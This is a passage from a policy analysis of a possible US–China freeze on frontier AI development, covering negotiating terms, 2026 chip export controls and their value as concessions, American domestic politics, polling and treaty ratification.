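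A fixed expiry date does not narrow the American lead, but it limits how long China must accept it. China could resume development after five years, for example, unless both governments renewed the agreement. But each would spend the last months preparing to race, probably with the United States ahead in chips, so an expiry date alone might not reassure Beijing.

### Terms that both countries could accept

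Dave Friedman argues that Plan A avoids the hardest part of the negotiation. The plan offers China access to American algorithms, time to catch up and a place near the frontier, the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. But a deal that kept a decisive American advantage would look like containment to Beijing. Friedman doubts that more information about the danger would resolve this conflict. Chinese leaders might understand the risks and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to a joint system that exposed their military research.

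Plan A concedes part of this. It assumes a wise American government, and its individual authors put the chance of the plan happening at only 3% to 15%. Its case for American consent is that the alternative to a tie is an uncontrolled race, in which the lead may be worthless. Astral Codex Ten adds that powerful AI would create a surplus large enough to satisfy everyone. That answers a government worried about how much it gains, but one worried about its position relative to the other could still object to how the surplus was divided.

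Suppose Washington would accept a freeze only if it eventually led by at least five points, and Beijing only if it eventually trailed by at most three, so that no ceiling would satisfy both. If both governments came to fear AI more, Washington might settle for a lead of two points and Beijing might tolerate a gap of six, and both would then accept any American lead from two to six points.

Verification could help create such a range, though Friedman writes that it cannot. A small lead is risky mainly because a rival might overtake the leader before anyone notices, so faster detection would let Washington accept a smaller lead. Friedman is more convincing when he says that inspection cannot make either country keep accepting the terms as power shifts and leaders change.

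He would start with narrower steps, such as advance notice of certain activities, visits to declared civilian data centres, shared tests for specific dangerous abilities, and concessions that either side could reverse. MIRI also proposes reaching its full treaty in stages, starting with measures to increase trust and transparency. These early steps would hardly change the gap, so neither country would weaken its position much by starting, but the dispute over the American lead would remain for a later negotiation.

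## Easing chip export controls as a concession

The United States could relax its export controls, which limit sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines to China, in exchange for China accepting a freeze. China is short of chips, so it might value this highly. But the same chips would help China develop better models quickly if it later broke the freeze, and the United States could not take back chips that had already been delivered.

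### The controls in late 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is their speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers they handle. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the bureau reviews sales to China case by case if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory speed is under a set limit. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify for this review. By default, the bureau refuses licenses for stronger chips, including Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin.

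Total exports of a chip to China cannot exceed half the number shipped to American customers. An American laboratory must test samples from every shipment, and buyers must keep unauthorised companies from using the chips remotely. The US government also takes 25% of the sale, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Trump’s green light for Nvidia chip sales to China* (2025).

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent time on them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there served Chinese customers. A rule that took effect on 19 November restricts this trade. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives Chinese companies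 access to more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this limit to the power of about 750 H200s. Data centres that already exceed it have 90 days to get a licence. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says the rule also covers remote access used to train models for Chinese companies.

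China also has trouble making its own chips. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that China cannot legally obtain these machines. American rules also restrict China's access to many other chipmaking tools and to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip.

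### Approved chips and delivered chips

By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 H200 and MI325X chips to companies with Chinese ties, according to the Associated Press's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million.

Deliveries were much smaller. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by late February, and in July a Commerce official told Congress that very few had shipped. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that Nvidia's licensed sales were $2.4 billion in the quarter ending 25 October, after which the company stopped shipping. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips.

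Beijing also limited H200 purchases. In January it let ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent buy more than 400,000 of the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia has received orders from Chinese customers for H200 GPUs* (2026). By May, buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing, which reportedly feared hidden vulnerabilities because the chips had to pass through American territory (Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*). In November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. At $30,000 each they would cost $18 billion, so Nvidia's reported sales cannot include most of them.

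After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the H200 would remain the most advanced chip China could buy. "I wouldn't anticipate any change in the policy," he told CNBC (International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*). He attributed low sales to "a paucity of orders" while China builds its own chips, and said China was "probably many years behind" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

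Chinese companies did want the chips, though. Alibaba alone sought about 950,000 and got permission for 75,000, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. So the shortage of orders seems to be due more to Beijing's policy than to a lack of demand.

### How much computing power relief would add

Since 12 million TPP equals about 750 H200s, each H200 has about 16,000 TPP. The 879,868 approved chips would total roughly 14 billion TPP if each MI325X counts as one H200.

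To express this as a share of China's AI computing power, we need the country's total, which is uncertain. American companies planned to deploy over 14 million AI processors in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*. Dividing that by nine, following Parrack's ratio, gives about 1.6 million for China. Many of those processors were probably weaker than an H200, but both countries have added more since. The table therefore uses two million H200s as a middle guess, with one million as the low guess and four million as the high one.

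| Chips delivered | Share of China's total if it already has 1 million | If it has 2 million | If it has 4 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 (one quarter's sales) | 7% | 4% | 2% |
| 600,000 (held in Hong Kong) | 38% | 23% | 13% |
| 879,868 (approved by May) | 47% | 31% | 18% |
| 3.4 million (requested) | 77% | 63% | 46% |

In the middle case, delivering every approved chip would reduce a nine-to-one American advantage to about six to one. Delivering all 3.4 million chips would reduce it to little more than three to one.

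The sales can also be compared with Huawei's output. Nvidia's $2.4 billion was about 2.2% of its data-centre revenue that quarter, and the analysis Anthropic cites puts Huawei's 2026 output at 4% of Nvidia's in computing power. If revenue roughly tracks computing power, the sales equalled a little over half of what Huawei produced in the same period, and all the approved chips would equal about a year and a half of Huawei's output. Both estimates are probably too high, because newer Nvidia chips provide more computing power per dollar than H200s.

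Chhabra says the best American chips are about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, but the H200's advantage is smaller because it is two generations old. Its memory may matter as much as its speed. The House Select Committee on China (2025) argues that controls on memory and chipmaking equipment have kept Chinese manufacturers from producing key components of AI chips at scale. Each H200 has 141 gigabytes of this scarce memory. Selling China the memory alone would strengthen Chinese industry more than selling finished chips, because it would let Huawei complete more chips of its own.

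### What extra chips do under each freeze

In a unilateral slowdown, China makes no commitments, so Washington would get nothing in return for easing chip export controls. The extra chips would speed up Chinese research while American research slowed, and the United States would lose its lead sooner.

Under a training-only freeze, China could legally use the chips to serve more customers and run more experiments. The effect on training would depend on the cap. An H200 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If training achieved 40% of that speed, the 150,000 chips approved for Tencent could supply as much compute as xAI used to train Grok 4 in about three months. A cap at the level of the largest American runs would therefore be much more valuable to China if export controls were also eased.

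Under a low cap, the extra chips would be of little use for training, but the cap would expose a gap in the November rule. A Chinese company could rent 750 H200s without triggering the rule's data-centre licence requirement, and at the same speed those chips would exceed MIRI's proposed limit of 10²⁴ operations in less than six weeks. The rule would therefore stop large commercial projects but could not enforce a strict freeze.

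A full freeze would also ban experiments aimed at better models, so China could legally use the chips only for adoption. That could still be a valuable concession to a government that wants AI in its factories and offices. But the chips would be equally useful in a breakout from either a full freeze or a training-only freeze.

In Gan's simple model, China takes 12 months to catch up in the earlier ten-point example. Under Gan's assumption about returns to compute, adding the approved chips to a stock of two million would make China's own research 20% faster and cut that time to 10.9 months. Adding all 3.4 million would cut it to 9.2 months.

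In Gan's monitoring game, the response window shrinks by about a quarter of a month for each month of compliance, so a concession that shortened the window by one month would end the agreement roughly four months sooner. Washington could offset some of this by adding chips of its own, but that would not directly give inspectors more time to catch a breakout.

### Which concessions Washington could withdraw

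| Form of relief | What Washington could stop | What China would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Older chips sold outright | Future deliveries | Chips already delivered |
| Chips in monitored data centres in China | Future deliveries | The chips, if it expelled the inspectors |
| Rented computing outside China | Access to the chips | Models and research results already produced |
| Staged release after inspections | Remaining batches | Batches already delivered |
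| Chipmaking machines and memory | Future deliveries and repairs | The machines and memory, and chips made with them |

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested in November 2025 that China might be allowed to buy Blackwell chips once they were two to four steps behind Nvidia's best. He said this might take 12 or 24 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Echoing Trump's sentiments, America's finance chief Bessent says the most advanced AI*. If chip development continued during a freeze, this policy would give China stronger chips every year or two without a new negotiation. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, had earlier proposed setting the limit just above what China could make itself. Easing controls only that far would improve the chips available to China less, but a large enough quantity could still erode the American advantage.

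Monitoring makes misuse easier to detect, but whether Washington can respond by cutting off China's access to the chips depends on where they are. Inspectors at a data centre near Shanghai might notice a forbidden training run, but they could not remove the chips. If the chips were in Malaysia, the data centre's operator could block China from using them. As with American models, though, Beijing might not want to send sensitive data abroad.

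Renting also seems to have been a larger trade than H200 sales. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Licensed H200 sales were under $10 billion a year when they stopped. The forecast overstates what China lost, because some of the affected chips would have served other customers. Nvidia also expects other buyers to make up for its losses. Even so, restoring rentals could be worth more to Chinese companies than restoring H200 sales.

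The legal basis is weaker for controlling rentals than for controlling physical exports. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that Commerce had advised that providing computing power as a service fell outside its regulations. The department had also supported a bill to give it authority over such services. If a court struck down the rule, Chinese companies would regain access and Washington would have one less concession to offer.

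Releasing chips in stages limits the loss if China breaks the agreement. Suppose Washington released 880,000 chips in eight equal batches, each after a successful inspection. If China broke the agreement after two batches, it would have gained 220,000 chips, adding 11% to a stock of two million instead of the 44% that all eight would add. This protection shrinks with each delivery and ends with the last, when China has no more batches to lose.

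A snap-back clause would restore the controls automatically after a violation. It would work well for rented computing, because operators could cut off access at once. It would stop further chip deliveries to China but leave the chips already there in place. The clause would also need an agreed way to establish a violation, so that Washington could not invent one.

### Opposition in Washington

Opponents of easing the controls think a lack of chips is the main thing holding China back. Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Moolenaar similarly wrote that total computing power, not the efficiency of each chip, will drive progress (Reuters' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*). By that argument, even old chips are dangerous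 in large numbers.

Others object to who the buyers are. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* quotes Chris McGuire, a former US official, who found it "astonishing" that more than 30% of the approved chips were for companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military firms. That figure includes Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, which Business Today says were not on the list when officials approved their licences. Tencent, whose share was about 17%, was already on it. Banning listed buyers would do little to stop a breakout, since the Chinese government could presumably order a civilian company to help.

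Aaron Bartnick, a former Biden administration official, complained that Washington seemed to have got little in return for allowing H200 sales (Hindustan Times' *U.S. Plans to Approve Export of Nvidia’s H200 Chip to China*). China can already buy H200s if both governments approve, so a new offer in exchange for a freeze would have to include larger quantities, better chips or easier rentals.

Trump might also struggle to deliver such an offer. In January the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for a bill to restrict AI chip exports to China, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). His administration is also divided. The Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) reports that Bessent spent months pushing for tighter controls while other advisers resisted. The November rule came out hours before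 Bessent and Trump left for Asia. It gave Washington a new restriction to trade away, though nothing suggests Bessent intended to trade it.

### Are the controls losing their value?

The opposite argument is that denying China chips makes it build its own. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defended H200 sales partly by arguing that they would discourage Huawei and others from trying harder to catch up with Nvidia. The Cairo Review argued in 2025 that the controls had cost American and allied companies dearly and blocked cooperation on AI safety, while Huawei worked to rebuild China's entire chip supply chain. If these critics are right, the controls will lose bargaining value each year, and Washington should trade them early.

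For now, however, the evidence suggests that Chinese factories are struggling to make advanced chips. The House committee says Huawei's 910C chip depended on parts made illegally in Taiwan, and that the next model, the 910D, was a step backwards because Chinese factories could not match those parts. It also cites a report that Beijing was rationing the capacity of SMIC, China's main maker of advanced chips. In Anthropic's figures, Huawei also falls further behind Nvidia in 2027. Both sources favour tight controls, and neither covers the later years of a long freeze, when Chinese factories might have improved.

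Beijing's behaviour counts against the idea that sales would keep China dependent on American chips. Stewart Baker, a former National Security Agency official, called that hope "a delusion" when Trump approved sales of the H200 to China. Beijing then held back hundreds of thousands of the chips even though Chinese companies wanted them. China might have sought self-sufficiency even without the controls, so this does not establish that they caused it to do so.

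China may also be refusing H200s in the hope of a better offer. In 2025 Beijing told companies not to use the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, and some analysts thought it was holding out for something like the H200. Washington approved the H200 within months. Beijing could now be trying to get Blackwell chips the same way.

Beijing reacted more strongly to the limits on renting chips. Its Commerce Ministry promised countermeasures against the November rule, which cut off access to chips more advanced than the H200s waiting in Hong Kong. Letting Chinese companies rent these chips again might be Washington's best first offer, because the companies value the access and American officials could end it if China broke the freeze. But renting would prolong the dependence that Beijing wants to end, so Beijing might hold out for memory or chipmaking machines, which would be much harder for Washington to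 take back.

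## American supporters and opponents of a freeze, and their use of China

A president who wanted to offer China chips or part of the American lead in return for a freeze would first need support at home. Nearly all the groups that argue about slowing AI discuss the rivalry with China, but they draw different conclusions from it.

| Group | What it wants | How it uses China |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory heads | Slower progress within the American lead | A reason not to slow too far |
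| Advocates of a mutual agreement | Limits in both countries | A partner facing the same danger |
| Sanders, Casar and Ansari | An American pause now, and a permanent ban on superintelligence | A country to bring into the ban later |
| Data-centre opponents | Fewer sites, or stricter terms for them | Mostly beside the point |
| Conservative populists | Limits on AI companies and on business with China | An enemy that American firms enrich |
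| White House | Fast development with few federal rules | The winner if America slows |
| China hawks in Congress | Tighter chip controls | A rival to keep short of chips |
| Chip sellers | More orders, including Chinese ones | A customer that will otherwise make its own chips |

### Supporters of slowing down

Before Amodei published his essay, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. It urged the US government to back international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it. The letter's proposal is narrower than a freeze because it concerns AI that builds AI. The letter does not define how pacing would work, so people who wanted a treaty and people who wanted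 only better testing could both sign it.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues for working with Beijing from the start. It says the two governments don't need to trust each other to cooperate, because a rogue AI that caused nationwide chaos could threaten the Communist Party's rule. It wants them to agree on what counts as a "genuine security threat", a phrase from a Chinese state television post. It also wants them to publish their research on controlling AI, because a country that kept a good control method secret would make its rival more likely to build something uncontrollable. These proposals are steps towards pacing and fall well short of MIRI's treaty.

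Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause the development of any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new federal department had staff and safety rules. "You hit the brakes," Sanders said in a statement carried by Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026) reports that companies could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems during the pause. People could keep using released models. "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT," Casar said, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

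The bill would at first slow only the United States, since China would be bound only if later agreements succeeded. American companies could still train new models on the scale of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which probably took slightly less than 10²⁵ operations, but not on the scale they are used to. The bill would also make export controls part of the effort to prevent superintelligence abroad. Beijing could complain about these chip controls, as it does about Amodei's, but it would have little basis for calling the bill a plan to preserve the American lead.

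Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat and an original sponsor, wants a pause at the top of her party's agenda "on day 1" of the new Congress. In late November she wrote that action "can't wait until 2027", VOA reports. Two bipartisan bills stop short of a pause. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful models. The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits and let the government step in when a model posed a catastrophic risk.

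Data-centre opponents have won more votes than any of these groups, though those votes were not about AI research. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) cites a count of roughly 45 local ballot measures in November, of which about 33 that restricted data centres passed. The main concerns were utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. Stopping construction would still affect the American position more than many safety rules would, because America's largest advantage is in computing power.

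Conservative populists distrust both the AI companies and China. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, signed a public statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it was safe and the public supported it. In a May 2026 survey by American Compass (2026), a conservative think tank, 76% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats agreed that the Communist Party controls both China's companies and its military, so helping one can help the other. Voters who think this way might back a freeze but reject the chip sales that could persuade China to join it.

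### Trump and Bessent

Trump's main argument against slowing down is that the United States is ahead. "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins," he said in Ireland on 13 September, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). That month he also called the fear of AI taking over a "hoax" and suggested people spreading it were helping opponents who "could also be China".

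Trump has since described China's position in ways that are hard to reconcile. On 24 September he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also" (Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026)). In a *60 Minutes* interview in November, he said he didn't "mind guardrails" and offered to work with Democrats on them, but rejected anything that would leave America in "a deep second position". He also said, "China has no guardrails, by the way" (Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*). On 20 November he announced the "joint guardrails" with Xi, and said of the technology, "Problem is, it may be too super" (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)).

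A day before that announcement, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* has "robust" in place of "globalist". The difference matters a little because Trump could object to global bodies and still make a deal with Xi alone, but he could not agree to a freeze if he objected to robust rules.

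His administration already delays some model releases. The Center for American Progress describes a secret licensing system in all but name, and says that export controls took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks. Such a system does not restrict development, and it puts American companies under rules that do not apply to Chinese open-weight models.

Bessent gave a different reason for refusing on 8 September, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Taken literally, he is objecting to a unilateral slowdown, and a verified Chinese commitment would answer that objection. He may also believe China would sign an agreement and then cheat, in which case only very good inspection would change his mind.

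House Speaker Mike Johnson matters mainly because he decides which bills reach a vote until the new Congress meets in January. In 2025 the House under his leadership passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

### Chip sellers and China hawks

Opponents of a freeze agree that America must win but disagree about selling chips to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favours sales, as did Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. Bessent is more hawkish. Trump told reporters on 20 November that he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none, though he warned that China would then "make them themselves".

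Chip companies have reason to fight both a freeze and export controls, since a freeze would reduce their orders and export controls cut them off from customers. A hawk in Congress might also oppose a freeze, but would rather give up Nvidia's Chinese sales than strengthen a rival.

### The November elections

Two funding networks spent heavily on AI in the midterms, and neither campaigned for a freeze. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, back Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules that override state laws. Amodei helps fund Public First, which wants stricter regulation. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports their results.

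| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | Over $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 17 | 48 |
| Elected when NDTV Profit reported | 10 | 41, with two races undecided |
| Best-known success | Helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote a Californian AI law | Helped defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's, in a primary |

The success rates are weak evidence of public opinion, because many of Leading the Future's candidates held safe seats. The group's clearest test was in South Carolina, where two allied committees spent $4.8 million backing the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Republicans usually win the state easily. But several Republicans backed by Public First also lost, in an election that gave Democrats both houses of Congress.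 The swing toward Democrats may explain these defeats better than voters' views on AI do.

Among OpenAI's leaders, Altman endorsed pacing in September, while Brockman had been funding the campaign against stricter rules. Brockman withdrew a further $25 million donation that month, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

In exit polls, 56% of voters called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their decision, and two-thirds expected AI to do society more harm than good. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits opposition to data centres with helping to shape key races. This gives the new majority a much stronger mandate to regulate data centres than to stop the training of better models.

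### What the polls asked

Support for slowing AI depends on what pollsters offer as the alternative. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) tested a pause without mentioning China. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns on AI safety, asked voters about something close to a freeze: a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. Other polls set caution against competition with China. Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) reports the results of one by Fox News, and Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) describes one by Change Research.

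| Poll | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | Favour or oppose a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place | 67% favour, 16% oppose |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Temporary ban, or no regulation | 63% to 17% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Temporary ban, or mandatory safety standards | 21% to 66% |
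| Fox News, December 2025 | Careful development, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
| Change Research, April 2026 | Stricter rules even if China might take the lead, or not | Majority for stricter rules |

Support for the ban falls by two-thirds when voters can choose safety standards instead. Many people who favour a pause when asked a yes-or-no question would therefore probably accept regulation instead. In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found the same preference. Very few Americans wanted to stop AI completely, more wanted to slow it, and most thought the United States must develop it faster than China.

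None of these polls asked voters about the same freeze with and without Chinese participation. A pollster could ask half the sample about an American halt and the other half about a halt that inspectors had confirmed in both countries. The nearest evidence is about negotiations, which are easier to support than a halt. In *National Tracking Poll #2605066* (2026), a May poll of Republican voters for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, 77% supported Trump negotiating an agreement with China and 9% opposed it.

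Distrust of Beijing could undo some of that support. In an older survey by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, 74% of respondents did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep an agreement limiting AI. After respondents considered the threat of China leading in AI, the share who wanted it developed as quickly as possible rose 14 points, but only to 33%.

### From an agreement to American law

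Under the Constitution, a president can ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators voting consent, or 67 if all 100 vote. If Democrats had 52 seats and all supported a freeze treaty, they would still need 15 Republicans, and 34 senators could block it.

A president can avoid a Senate vote on a treaty by signing an executive agreement, but the next president can drop it just as easily. Beijing would have to consider whether a promise from Trump would last after he leaves office in January 2029. A treaty is safer but not permanent, since presidents have withdrawn from arms treaties without asking the Senate. A middle course is an agreement that both houses of Congress approve by ordinary legislation, as they did with SALT I's limits on missiles in 1972. American law forbids the government from accepting militarily significant limits on armaments without a treaty or legislation, though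 lawyers could argue about whether that covers AI models.

An agreement would also have to legally bind private laboratories, which would probably take a new statute. The Sanders and Casar bills are still in committee and expire with the current Congress, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in January. The bills would then usually need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and Trump could veto them.

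Congress has more direct power over chips. It gave the Commerce Department its authority over exports, and it can write limits into law that a president could not trade away in negotiations. Trump could veto a tighter law, but two-thirds of both houses could override him. The 42–2 committee vote in January suggests that support for such limits crosses party lines. China would therefore have reason to doubt an American offer of chips unless Congress had approved it.

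### Three ways to argue for a freeze

Preserving the lead is the argument most familiar to officials and laboratory heads, but it is a weak one for the public. Only 12% of Americans thought the United States was more advanced in AI, while 36% thought China was (Pew Research Center, 2026), so a campaign to protect the lead would first have to convince most people that it exists. The same survey found that 43% considered American leadership extremely or very important (EMARKETER's *Americans doubt US AI leadership as China gains an edge in perception*). RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reported 72%, but it counted every score of six or more on a scale from zero to ten.

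Arguments about domestic harm appeal to more people. In an AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about eight in ten wanted the government to give high priority to protecting workers, compared with slightly under half for competing with China. But worries about jobs and electricity bills lead more naturally to retraining, electricity tariffs for data centres and local bans than to a freeze. Even the bans lose support when safeguards are offered instead. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 57% preferred no local data centre to one without AI rules, but only 38% preferred none to one with safeguards.

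Keeping AI under human control is as popular a goal as protecting workers and a much better argument for limiting development. The AI Policy Institute found that 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans would not let companies build AI smarter than humans until the companies could show they could control it. Human control is the most promising basis for a majority in favor of limits, provided the agreement binds China and inspectors can verify compliance. Mandatory standards would still be easier to pass than a freeze, and a majority would probably support a freeze only if standards had visibly failed.

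The argument that a freeze would preserve the American lead would alienate Beijing most, because it confirms what the Global Times already tells its readers. Arguments about domestic harm are less offensive to China but could weaken the American bargaining position. If local votes stopped enough data centres, the American advantage in chips would shrink without China signing anything, so China could simply wait. An appeal to human control fits Xi's public statements and the Chinese request to separate real threats from competition.

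American negotiators could not keep these arguments separate for long. To win the last 15 Republican votes needed for a treaty, a president might have to promise senators that the treaty would keep America ahead, and the Senate would debate that promise in public while China was still deciding whether to ratify.
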